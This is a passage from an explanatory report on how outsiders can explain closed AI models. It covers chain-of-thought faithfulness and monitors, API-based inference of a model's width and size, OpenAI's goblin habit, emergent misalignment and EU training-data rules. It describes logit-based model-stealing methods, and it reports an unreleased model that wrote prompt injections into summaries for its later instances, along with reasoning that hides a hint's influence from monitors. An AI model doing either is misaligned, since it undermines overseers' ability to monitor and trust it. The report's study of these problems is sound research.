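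The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions and a planted hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. In one case, it had correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II concerned pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the prompt cited a "Stanford professor".

A monitor running on GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 test cases, 11 switched answers and 11 controls. But every switched answer was wrong, every control was right, and the monitor had access to the correct answers. A rule that ignored the reasoning and checked only whether the final answer was correct would also have scored 22 out of 22.

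To look for the mechanism, the researchers copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, one part of the model at a time. If m is the correct option's logit minus the hinted option's, the share of the original preference that the copying restores is:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after copying, R is 3/6, or 0.5. If a part of the model carried the hint's influence, its R should be higher in switched cases than in controls. None of the seven tests established this difference. The influence may be spread across the model, or the method may be too crude to find it.

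The traces mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases examined, but those mentions may not match what the hint did inside the model. If a university wanted to audit a tutoring assistant, Li and colleagues would therefore approve using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a hint in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

### Shortening the reasoning

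Long chains of thought are expensive, so developers have an incentive to train models to write shorter ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested the effects of such training on three small open-weight models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026). One training method cut off answers at a fixed limit, another put a target length in the prompt, and a third rewarded answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

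The measure of faithfulness was NSG, the score of predictive value that Mayne and colleagues used for self-explanations. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With a target length, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its NSG dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But the third method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in how consistently a model answered the same question (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others, and glucose appeared in its reasoning as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. NSG on that task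 fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, because the reasoning still described a glucose rule that the answers no longer reliably followed.

Monitorability held up better, since a monitor that read only the reasoning could still usually detect when a user's views or a colleague's suggested diagnosis had changed the answer, except after very heavy compression. One likely reason is that mentioning such an influence takes a single sentence, while explaining a diagnosis can take thousands of tokens.

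These results don't transfer directly to the summaries that companies display. A separate model writes those, so summarizing can't make the original model's answers less consistent, but the summary could leave out the one sentence that a monitor needs.

### Testing the tests

All of this work depends on measures of faithfulness that researchers have seldom been able to check. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out, and used them to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most existing metrics did little better than guessing, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, and a different metric was best for individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.59.

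Metrics can also contradict each other. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) measured how much a model's output shifts when they remove its reasoning. The output should shift more if the model relies on that reasoning. They compared two models, and the output shifted less for the one that mentioned planted hints more often and so seemed more faithful. They concluded that the metric was biased, but how often a model mentions planted hints is itself a doubtful guide to faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reports training models to score better on particular metrics, concludes that researchers should not treat the metrics as interchangeable.

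Many of these tests involve deleting or rewriting part of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Anthropic's customers must send Claude's encrypted reasoning back unchanged, and the API ignores any text they write in place of a summary it has omitted. They can still test the causes that a summary mentions by editing the prompt. For the bakery loan, they could remove the missed payment and run the request again, but the summary would give them no reason to test the bank's instructions.

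## Estimating a hidden model's size and structure

Outsiders can sometimes infer parts of a model's structure from the numbers its API returns, because those numbers depend on it. Editing prompts, studying surrogates and asking the model for its reasons do not reveal this structure. Given enough log-probabilities, outsiders can calculate the model's hidden dimension, or width, which is how many numbers make up its internal state at each layer. Researchers have also tried to infer the number of layers from response times, and the total number of weights, or parameters, from the factual knowledge in the model's answers.

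### Why outputs reveal a model's width

In the product z · u that gives a token's logit, the last internal state z changes with every prompt, but the token's vector u is fixed. Suppose a toy model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, with the vectors yes = (1, 0), no = (0, 1), maybe = (1, 1), later = (2, 1) and never = (1, −1). Three prompts might produce these logits:

| Prompt | z (hidden from outsiders) | yes | no | maybe | later | never |
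|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

The third row is twice the first row minus the second. Any third prompt would give a row that combines the first two, because every possible z is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and its logits are the same combination of the first two rows. An outsider who has the first two rows and sees only −1 and 3 in the third can calculate the other three logits.

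The rank of a table is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. This table has a rank of 2, and adding more prompts would never raise it. In general, if Z is a table of n internal states and U holds the token vectors, then:

logits = Z × U, where Z has d columns and U has d rows

The rank of the product of Z and U can't exceed d, and it equals d if both matrices have rank d. An outsider can then find d by collecting outputs from more than d prompts and counting the linearly independent rows, without seeing z or U.

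APIs return log-probabilities rather than logits, and the two differ by a constant C within each row. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that this hardly matters, because subtracting each row's average removes C and leaves the rank at d or below.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. Researchers instead compute the table's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each of a set of independent directions, and look for a sharp drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on open-weight models. For one model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

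The method finds the number of dimensions the outputs occupy, which may differ from the number the designers chose. GPT-2 Small has a hidden dimension of 768, but the method found 757, apparently because the model effectively uses only that many. The count can also overstate how much information the state contains. Points of the form (x, x²) span two dimensions even though x alone determines each point, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that pass information through a narrow nonlinear layer.

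### The results of 2024

At the time, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. The two teams used these adjustments to recover the log-probabilities of the other tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried their method on five of its models. For a dollar or two each, they found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. It also confirmed their figures for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish the numbers.

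Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole table of token vectors for ada and babbage, for under $20, though only up to a linear transformation. In the toy model, doubling the first number in every token vector and halving the first number in every z would leave all the logits unchanged, so no one could tell from the outputs which version is real. The recovered table still provides more information than the single direction that log-odds reveal. But z comes at the end of the computation, and they saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it.

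Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's size depended on two guesses, and they had no confirmation from OpenAI. The singular values of the model's outputs dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Designers usually choose a power of two for a model's width, and corrupted outputs can only make the width look larger, so the researchers guessed that it was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion for each token. They added that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token.

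OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Many providers no longer let users adjust logits and now return at most the log-probability of the token the model produced.

### NightVision

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, asked whether that single number is still enough. Their method, NightVision, repeatedly runs prompts with very unpredictable continuations. Each run reveals one entry in the table of log-probabilities. Once enough prompts have produced enough of the same tokens, they keep the part of the table without gaps and estimate its rank.

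For depth, they use the time a model takes to respond to long prompts. If L is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the prompt, then:

time ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

The researchers fit β and α on open models whose structure they know. With an estimate of d, the response times then give L. To get the number of parameters, they assume that the model is built like Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of V tokens, their formula comes to roughly:

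parameters ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, the first term is 1.0 billion and the second is 7.0 billion, which gives the right total of 8 billion.

The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The average error for hidden dimension was 23%. Four estimates were exact and 12 were within 10%, but the worst were off by 49 to 64%. Given an accurate hidden dimension, the average error for models above 3 billion parameters was about 53% for depth and parameter count. When the researchers used their own estimates of hidden dimension, the errors at the largest budget averaged about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The depth error was probably lower here because two errors partly cancelled.

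NightVision needed more than 200 billion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. This was 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack needed for the same accuracy. Even at a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $200,000. Wider models need more tokens, and no model in the test was wider than 4,096.

Response times are also harder to interpret on a commercial service, because an outsider doesn't know what hardware the provider uses or how many other requests share it. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, and even under those controlled conditions the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the rest.

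The "restrictive API access" in the paper's title is also more access than users now get to several leading models. The first half of the method can't be run without any log-probabilities, and the second half depends on the first.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its text answers alone. It relies on facts that a model must have stored because it can't work them out, such as the year a small museum opened. Storing these facts takes up parameters. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion such facts would need at least 4.5 billion parameters.

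No one can test everything a model knows, so Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and gave them to 93 open-weight models of known size. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li could then use this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size.

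The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The largest open model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion, so most of that range is extrapolation.

On Li's line, a 5-point drop in accuracy halves the estimated size, and a model can lose 5 points just by refusing to answer when it is unsure. Without reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

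The scoring rule matters just as much. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two problems. About a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers or places shared a name. The code also raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot and lose marks for wrong answers, so a given gain in accuracy seemed to require many more parameters. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust that number either.

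Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He listed twelve combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Two of the rules fitted all the open models fairly well, with r² of 0.92 and 0.88, but gave 8.3 and 3.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. A good fit to models of known size is therefore weak evidence that a rule can estimate the size of a much stronger one. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which removes the zeroing problem, but its 90% interval still excludes the uncertainty from the choice of scoring rule.

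### Estimates from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it continues random snippets of famous texts. Almost every model was trained on *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution many times, so differences in how well models continue them should mostly reflect how much they can store. Nikolić used 37 such texts and fitted a curve to 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. When he left out each model in turn, every size prediction was within a factor of two.

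Mixture-of-experts models break this relationship. For 16 open ones, Nikolić's method gave only lower bounds. All of them were correct, but they ranged from 11 to 86% of the true size, so there is no fixed factor by which to scale them up. Since nobody outside the companies knows which closed models use this design, he reports lower bounds for them as well. The table shows the estimates behind those bounds next to Li's:

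| Model | Nikolić, from famous texts | Li, from obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 billion | 1.3 trillion |

The two columns rank the models differently. Nikolić's figure for Opus 4.6 is seven times his figure for GPT-4.1, while Li's figures make GPT-4.1 the larger model. The sizes themselves don't strictly contradict each other, because a model with 2.2 trillion parameters does have more than 122 billion. Differences in training data, refusals or architecture could each explain the disagreement, and an outsider can't tell which does. There is no way to find out which column is closer to the true sizes without something like OpenAI's confirmation of the 2024 results, which was a rare exception.

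### What this adds to an explanation

Knowing a hidden model's size can help narrow the search for a surrogate, but comparing the models' log-odds, as Chlenski and colleagues did, is more direct. A researcher who has the resources to estimate a model's width can also make this comparison.

Shared wrong answers in Li's data are another clue about which models resemble each other. Unrelated models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while versions that share weights do so in 30 to 55% of the cases where both are wrong. This could help a researcher judge whether findings about one version of Claude are likely to hold for the next, but the samples are small. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave no matching answers on the 15 questions that both got wrong. Li takes this as a sign of retraining, but a true matching rate of 10% would produce the same result about a fifth of the time.

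Width is more useful for checking a specific claim. If a company claimed to be serving LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden dimension of 8,192, and a large enough table of its outputs had a rank of 4,096, the claim would almost certainly be false. A rank of 8,192 would be weaker evidence for the claim, because other models share that width and a provider can fake a higher rank. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding random noise along extra dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues note that if a model's log-probabilities change but the space they occupy doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. This would help someone investigating a sudden change in the bank's loan advice narrow down the cause.

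Knowing the model's size and structure still wouldn't explain the advice it gave the bakery owner. If the bank fine-tuned all the weights until the assistant approved every loan, the owner would get the opposite answer from a model with the same width, depth and number of parameters.

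## Tracing a habit to its cause in training: the goblin case

Finding where a model's habit came from requires examining its training, which outsiders usually can't do. When OpenAI's models began comparing all sorts of things to goblins, the company could look into their training. *Where the goblins came from*, a short post OpenAI published on April 29, 2026, traces the habit through several stages of training. The public seldom gets to see this for a commercial model.

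### What users saw

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, though the habit may have started earlier. By GPT-5.4, in March 2026, it was obvious. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a Hacker News forum thread from about March 10, the user pants2 complained that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives more examples, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

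In April, OpenAI posted the code for its coding agent, Codex, on GitHub, including the standing instructions for GPT-5.5. One line, which Willison (2026) quoted on April 28, began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and made an exception only for clearly relevant cases. The line appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Ethan Mollick, cited in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, reasoned that companies usually keep such instructions short, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without this one. That was a sensible inference about the habit, but the line did not show what caused it.

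### Guesses and a misleading test

People proposed several explanations. In the March thread, pants2 suspected a cause in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. One reply suggested that "gremlins" and similar words are a compact way to describe messy problems, and another that OpenAI had added the words as a watermark. After the Codex line spread, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. Others suspected training on programming problems.

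*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI published its account, collected several of these guesses and tried to test them. The writer queried five models through the API, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times per prompt. When the prompt asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten answers to a question about fantasy and adventure. The writer took this as evidence against Alexander's theory and leaned towards the explanation that the goblins were a habit that coding sometimes brings out. In a later update, the writer conceded that Alexander seemed to have been right.

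Ten runs are too few to rule out much. If GPT-5.5 had mentioned goblins in a fifth of its answers, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none in ten runs. The prompts were also a poor match for the complaint. Users were seeing goblins as metaphors in explanations of contracts and ovens, but these prompts asked for single words or invited talk of literal goblins. Arena, a website where people compare models, had better evidence. It plotted how often GPT models used such words in its own traffic and confirmed that the habit existed.

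A commenter on the post came close to an input explanation. The commenter's standing instructions asked for a wry sense of humour, and goblins came up every other turn in one conversation. An outsider could have tested this by asking the same questions with and without a request for playfulness. A large difference in how often goblins appeared would have shown that playful instructions make the model mention them more, but not why GPT-5.4 associated goblins with playfulness.

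### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI had made a first check in November, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a review of verbal tics. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, to 2.75 times the earlier level, and "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming. The bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which took in much more than word counts:

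| What OpenAI examined | What it found | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses, split by personality setting | "Nerdy" supplied 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Usage logs, with each user's setting |
| Scores for outputs with and without the words | The Nerdy reward favoured the words in 76.2% of datasets | Training outputs and their scores |
| Mention rates over the course of training | They rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction | Samples from successive stages of training |
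| Fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 | Many contained "goblin" or "gremlin" | The fine-tuning data |

Nerdy was one of several personalities that users could choose. It added an instruction describing the model as a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who undercuts pretension through language. To see how concentrated the goblins were, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

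- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

On these figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average non-Nerdy response. Still, a third of all mentions were in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

OpenAI then examined reinforcement learning, using Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for outputs that contained either word.

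OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, so the reward did not explain the third of goblin mentions that occurred without the instruction. Those mentions had also risen, which suggested that the habit had spread. OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs containing goblins became fine-tuning examples, making the model even more likely to mention them. The search of the GPT-5.5 data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

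All of this required outside-the-box access, though none of the steps involved reading activations. OpenAI traced the habit to training, but the post doesn't explain what happens inside GPT-5.4 when it mentions a goblin.

### How good the evidence is

Every step in the table is correlational. The 78-fold difference, for example, doesn't show that Nerdy training caused it. An instruction to be playful might make any model mention goblins more often, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI says the instruction partly explains the style. The post prints most of the instruction, so outsiders can add that text to their own prompts and measure its effect on any model still available.

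The comparison of rewards is stronger evidence because it holds the task constant. The reward favoured the creature words in 76.2% of datasets, a figure that requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour the words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance. But OpenAI picked out this reward because it stood out from others, and that selection makes a high percentage somewhat more likely to occur by chance.

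The reward may also have favoured playful writing in general, which tends to mention goblins more often. OpenAI could test this by taking an output that contains "little goblin", changing the phrase to "little problem" and scoring it again. The post doesn't describe such a test or explain why the reward favoured creatures. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say who or what produced them, so Alexander's explanation that the raters liked goblins is still a guess.

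I expect most readers to accept too easily the next claim, that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting to everything else. Mentions would also have risen both with and without the instruction if some other part of training had encouraged goblins everywhere. GPT-5.5 does fit the claim, since it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. The feedback loop has the least support, because finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that the loop could have operated, but not how much it added.

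To confirm the account, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and count mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. Another pair of runs, with and without the creature examples in the fine-tuning data, would measure the feedback loop. These runs would take a lot of computing to explain a minor verbal habit. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a decline in goblin mentions in later models would support the account as a whole without showing which change mattered. The main claim is probably right, because the usage logs and the reward scores are separate records and both link the habit to Nerdy.

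Outsiders have to take nearly all the figures on trust. They can confirm that the habit existed and that GPT-5.5 had an instruction against it, but the logs, scores and fine-tuning examples are private, and public descriptions of training data are rarely that detailed. The stakes are low with goblins, but they were higher when xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Mother Jones, the company blamed this on an employee's "unauthorized modification".

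OpenAI has since begun to publish more about model misbehaviour, though not necessarily about its causes. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a framework from September 2026 under which the company reports incidents whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" them. In one of the first reports, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its work so that later instances of itself could continue it. In 27 cases during training, the model included what amounted to prompt injections in these summaries.

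### Tracing habits in public data

Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, connects the goblins to "chunky post-training", a term from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Developers assemble post-training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, but a model can also learn accidental patterns in them.

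Murray and colleagues built a black-box search for the resulting mistakes. It writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as a formal tone or a mention of cars. Another model scores the responses for a chosen fault, and the search reuses the features of the prompts that produced the worst ones. When they searched for responses that contradicted the user without good reason, 52% of the final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one, as did 23% for GPT-5.1. For example, Haiku rejected the claim that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

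The researchers had to stop there with the closed models, but they could go further with Tülu 3, whose developers have released all its post-training data. Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its data included about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model had apparently learned to reject any question in that form. The researchers then trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding examples about real inventors, reduced the false denials.

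The goblin account lacks this test. But the test covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the goblin habit apparently began in reinforcement learning, where there may be no single set of examples to remove.

Knowing the training data can also suggest which prompt edits to try. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Many of the answers used a software tool that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to unrelated problems made fake uses of the tool 50% more frequent and lowered the model's accuracy. An outsider could have run this experiment without the data, but would have had little reason to think of it.

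### What a fine-tuning service adds

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples. The company trains a private copy, and the customer queries it through the API without seeing the weights. This lets researchers experiment with training instead of guessing about it.

Betley and colleagues used such a service in 2025 to discover emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model then gave malicious responses to prompts unrelated to code. Prompting the original GPT-4o could not have shown this, because the behaviour appeared only after the extra training.

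Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers did not have this effect, which shows that it depended on the errors. When the researchers varied the proportion of bad examples, 25% was enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, while insecure code took 75%.

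A customer could have run these comparisons too. They establish a cause more firmly than anything in the goblin account, because the researchers chose the training data and changed one thing at a time. But they only show what a certain kind of data can do to a finished model, not that such data caused any habit the model already had.

The result may also depend on earlier training, which remains hidden. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

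Fine-tuning could have tested, on a small scale, the weakest step in the goblin explanation, which is that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy instruction. A researcher could train a model on playful, goblin-filled answers, each preceded by that instruction, then count the goblins in its answers without the instruction. A second copy, trained on the same answers with the creatures edited out, would provide the comparison. If goblins appeared only in the first copy's answers, the test would show that the habit can spread this way, but not that it did so in GPT-5.4. The test would also leave out reinforcement learning unless the fine-tuning service offered it.

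### What internal access added

OpenAI's researchers could also look for the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features in GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen on the test prompts. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model began to misbehave, and weakened the most promising ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.

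Ten features passed both tests. The strongest responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too, even in unrelated conversations.

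The interventions show more than a correlation, although the features could still be one part of a more complicated process. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It identifies the persona before any harmful fine-tuning, so the persona can't simply be a description of what the fine-tuning changed, and it compares its interventions with matched random ones.

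Internal access also revealed that the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The model still scored zero on the misalignment test at that point, so a customer of the fine-tuning service would have seen nothing wrong.

### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, it closed the platform to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models.

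OpenAI's fine-tuning service was already out of date. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that it offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore could not have used it to run the goblin experiment on GPT-5.4 itself.

Outside researchers can still fine-tune open-weight models, and some of what OpenAI found in GPT-4o seems to hold for those models too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in every model tested, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment, so picking out the relevant ones took some judgement. The overlap with GPT-4o is encouraging for studying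 open models in place of closed ones, but the comparison depended on OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o.

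## What developers publish about training data

OpenAI voluntarily described some of its training data when it explained the goblins. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and California has had a looser law since January 2026. An outsider looking for a training explanation could reasonably start with these documents, but most of the summaries from the largest companies are vague, and legislators wrote the laws mainly for copyright holders and other people whose data the companies use.

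### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks. According to Recital 107, a passage that explains the Act's aims, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes among these others people whose personal data the developers collected, businesses that build on the models, and researchers who want to study a model's limitations.

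The Commission published the notice on July 24, 2025, with a template that developers must use:

| Part of the template | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| General information | The model, the types of content (such as text or video) and the amount of each, in one of three very broad ranges |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones |
| Private datasets | Limited details of licensed data, and names of other private datasets only if they are publicly known |
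| Scraped websites | The crawlers used, the collection period, and the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on data from its own users, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the AI models that generated it, if they are on the market |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content |

If a company's crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages, had collected text from 10 million sites, the company would list the million that supplied the most. A small forum would probably not be among them, even if the model had learned a peculiar phrase from it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer copyright holders who ask about sites not on the list.

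The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but it does not have to name individual works or give the exact mix of sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template's broad ranges, since the organisation had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. The mandatory parts of the template also exclude documents that a model retrieves while answering, although the Commission acknowledges that these may strongly influence the answer. A full summary would therefore not have helped anyone trace the advice to put glue on pizza, which came from a joke the model had retrieved.

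The duty applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-weight ones. A developer that releases a model after August 2, 2025 must publish the summary by the time of release, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers have until August 2, 2027 for older models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the closed models in many of the studies described above. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become the legal provider of the modified version needs to summarise only the data it added.

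### The first inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular book or website was in the training data.

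The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned the security of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies about copyright, Euractiv reported in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had either not published a summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

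Companies must answer such requests, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that an incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. But a request is only a preliminary step. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on September 1 without naming the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on October 11 that the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not yet named the companies.

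According to Virkkunen's description, the Commission would not have sent one of the copyright requests to a developer that had published a vague summary and answered informal questions. The Commission seems to be starting with the companies that have published nothing, so the quality of published summaries has had less official attention.

### Grading the summaries

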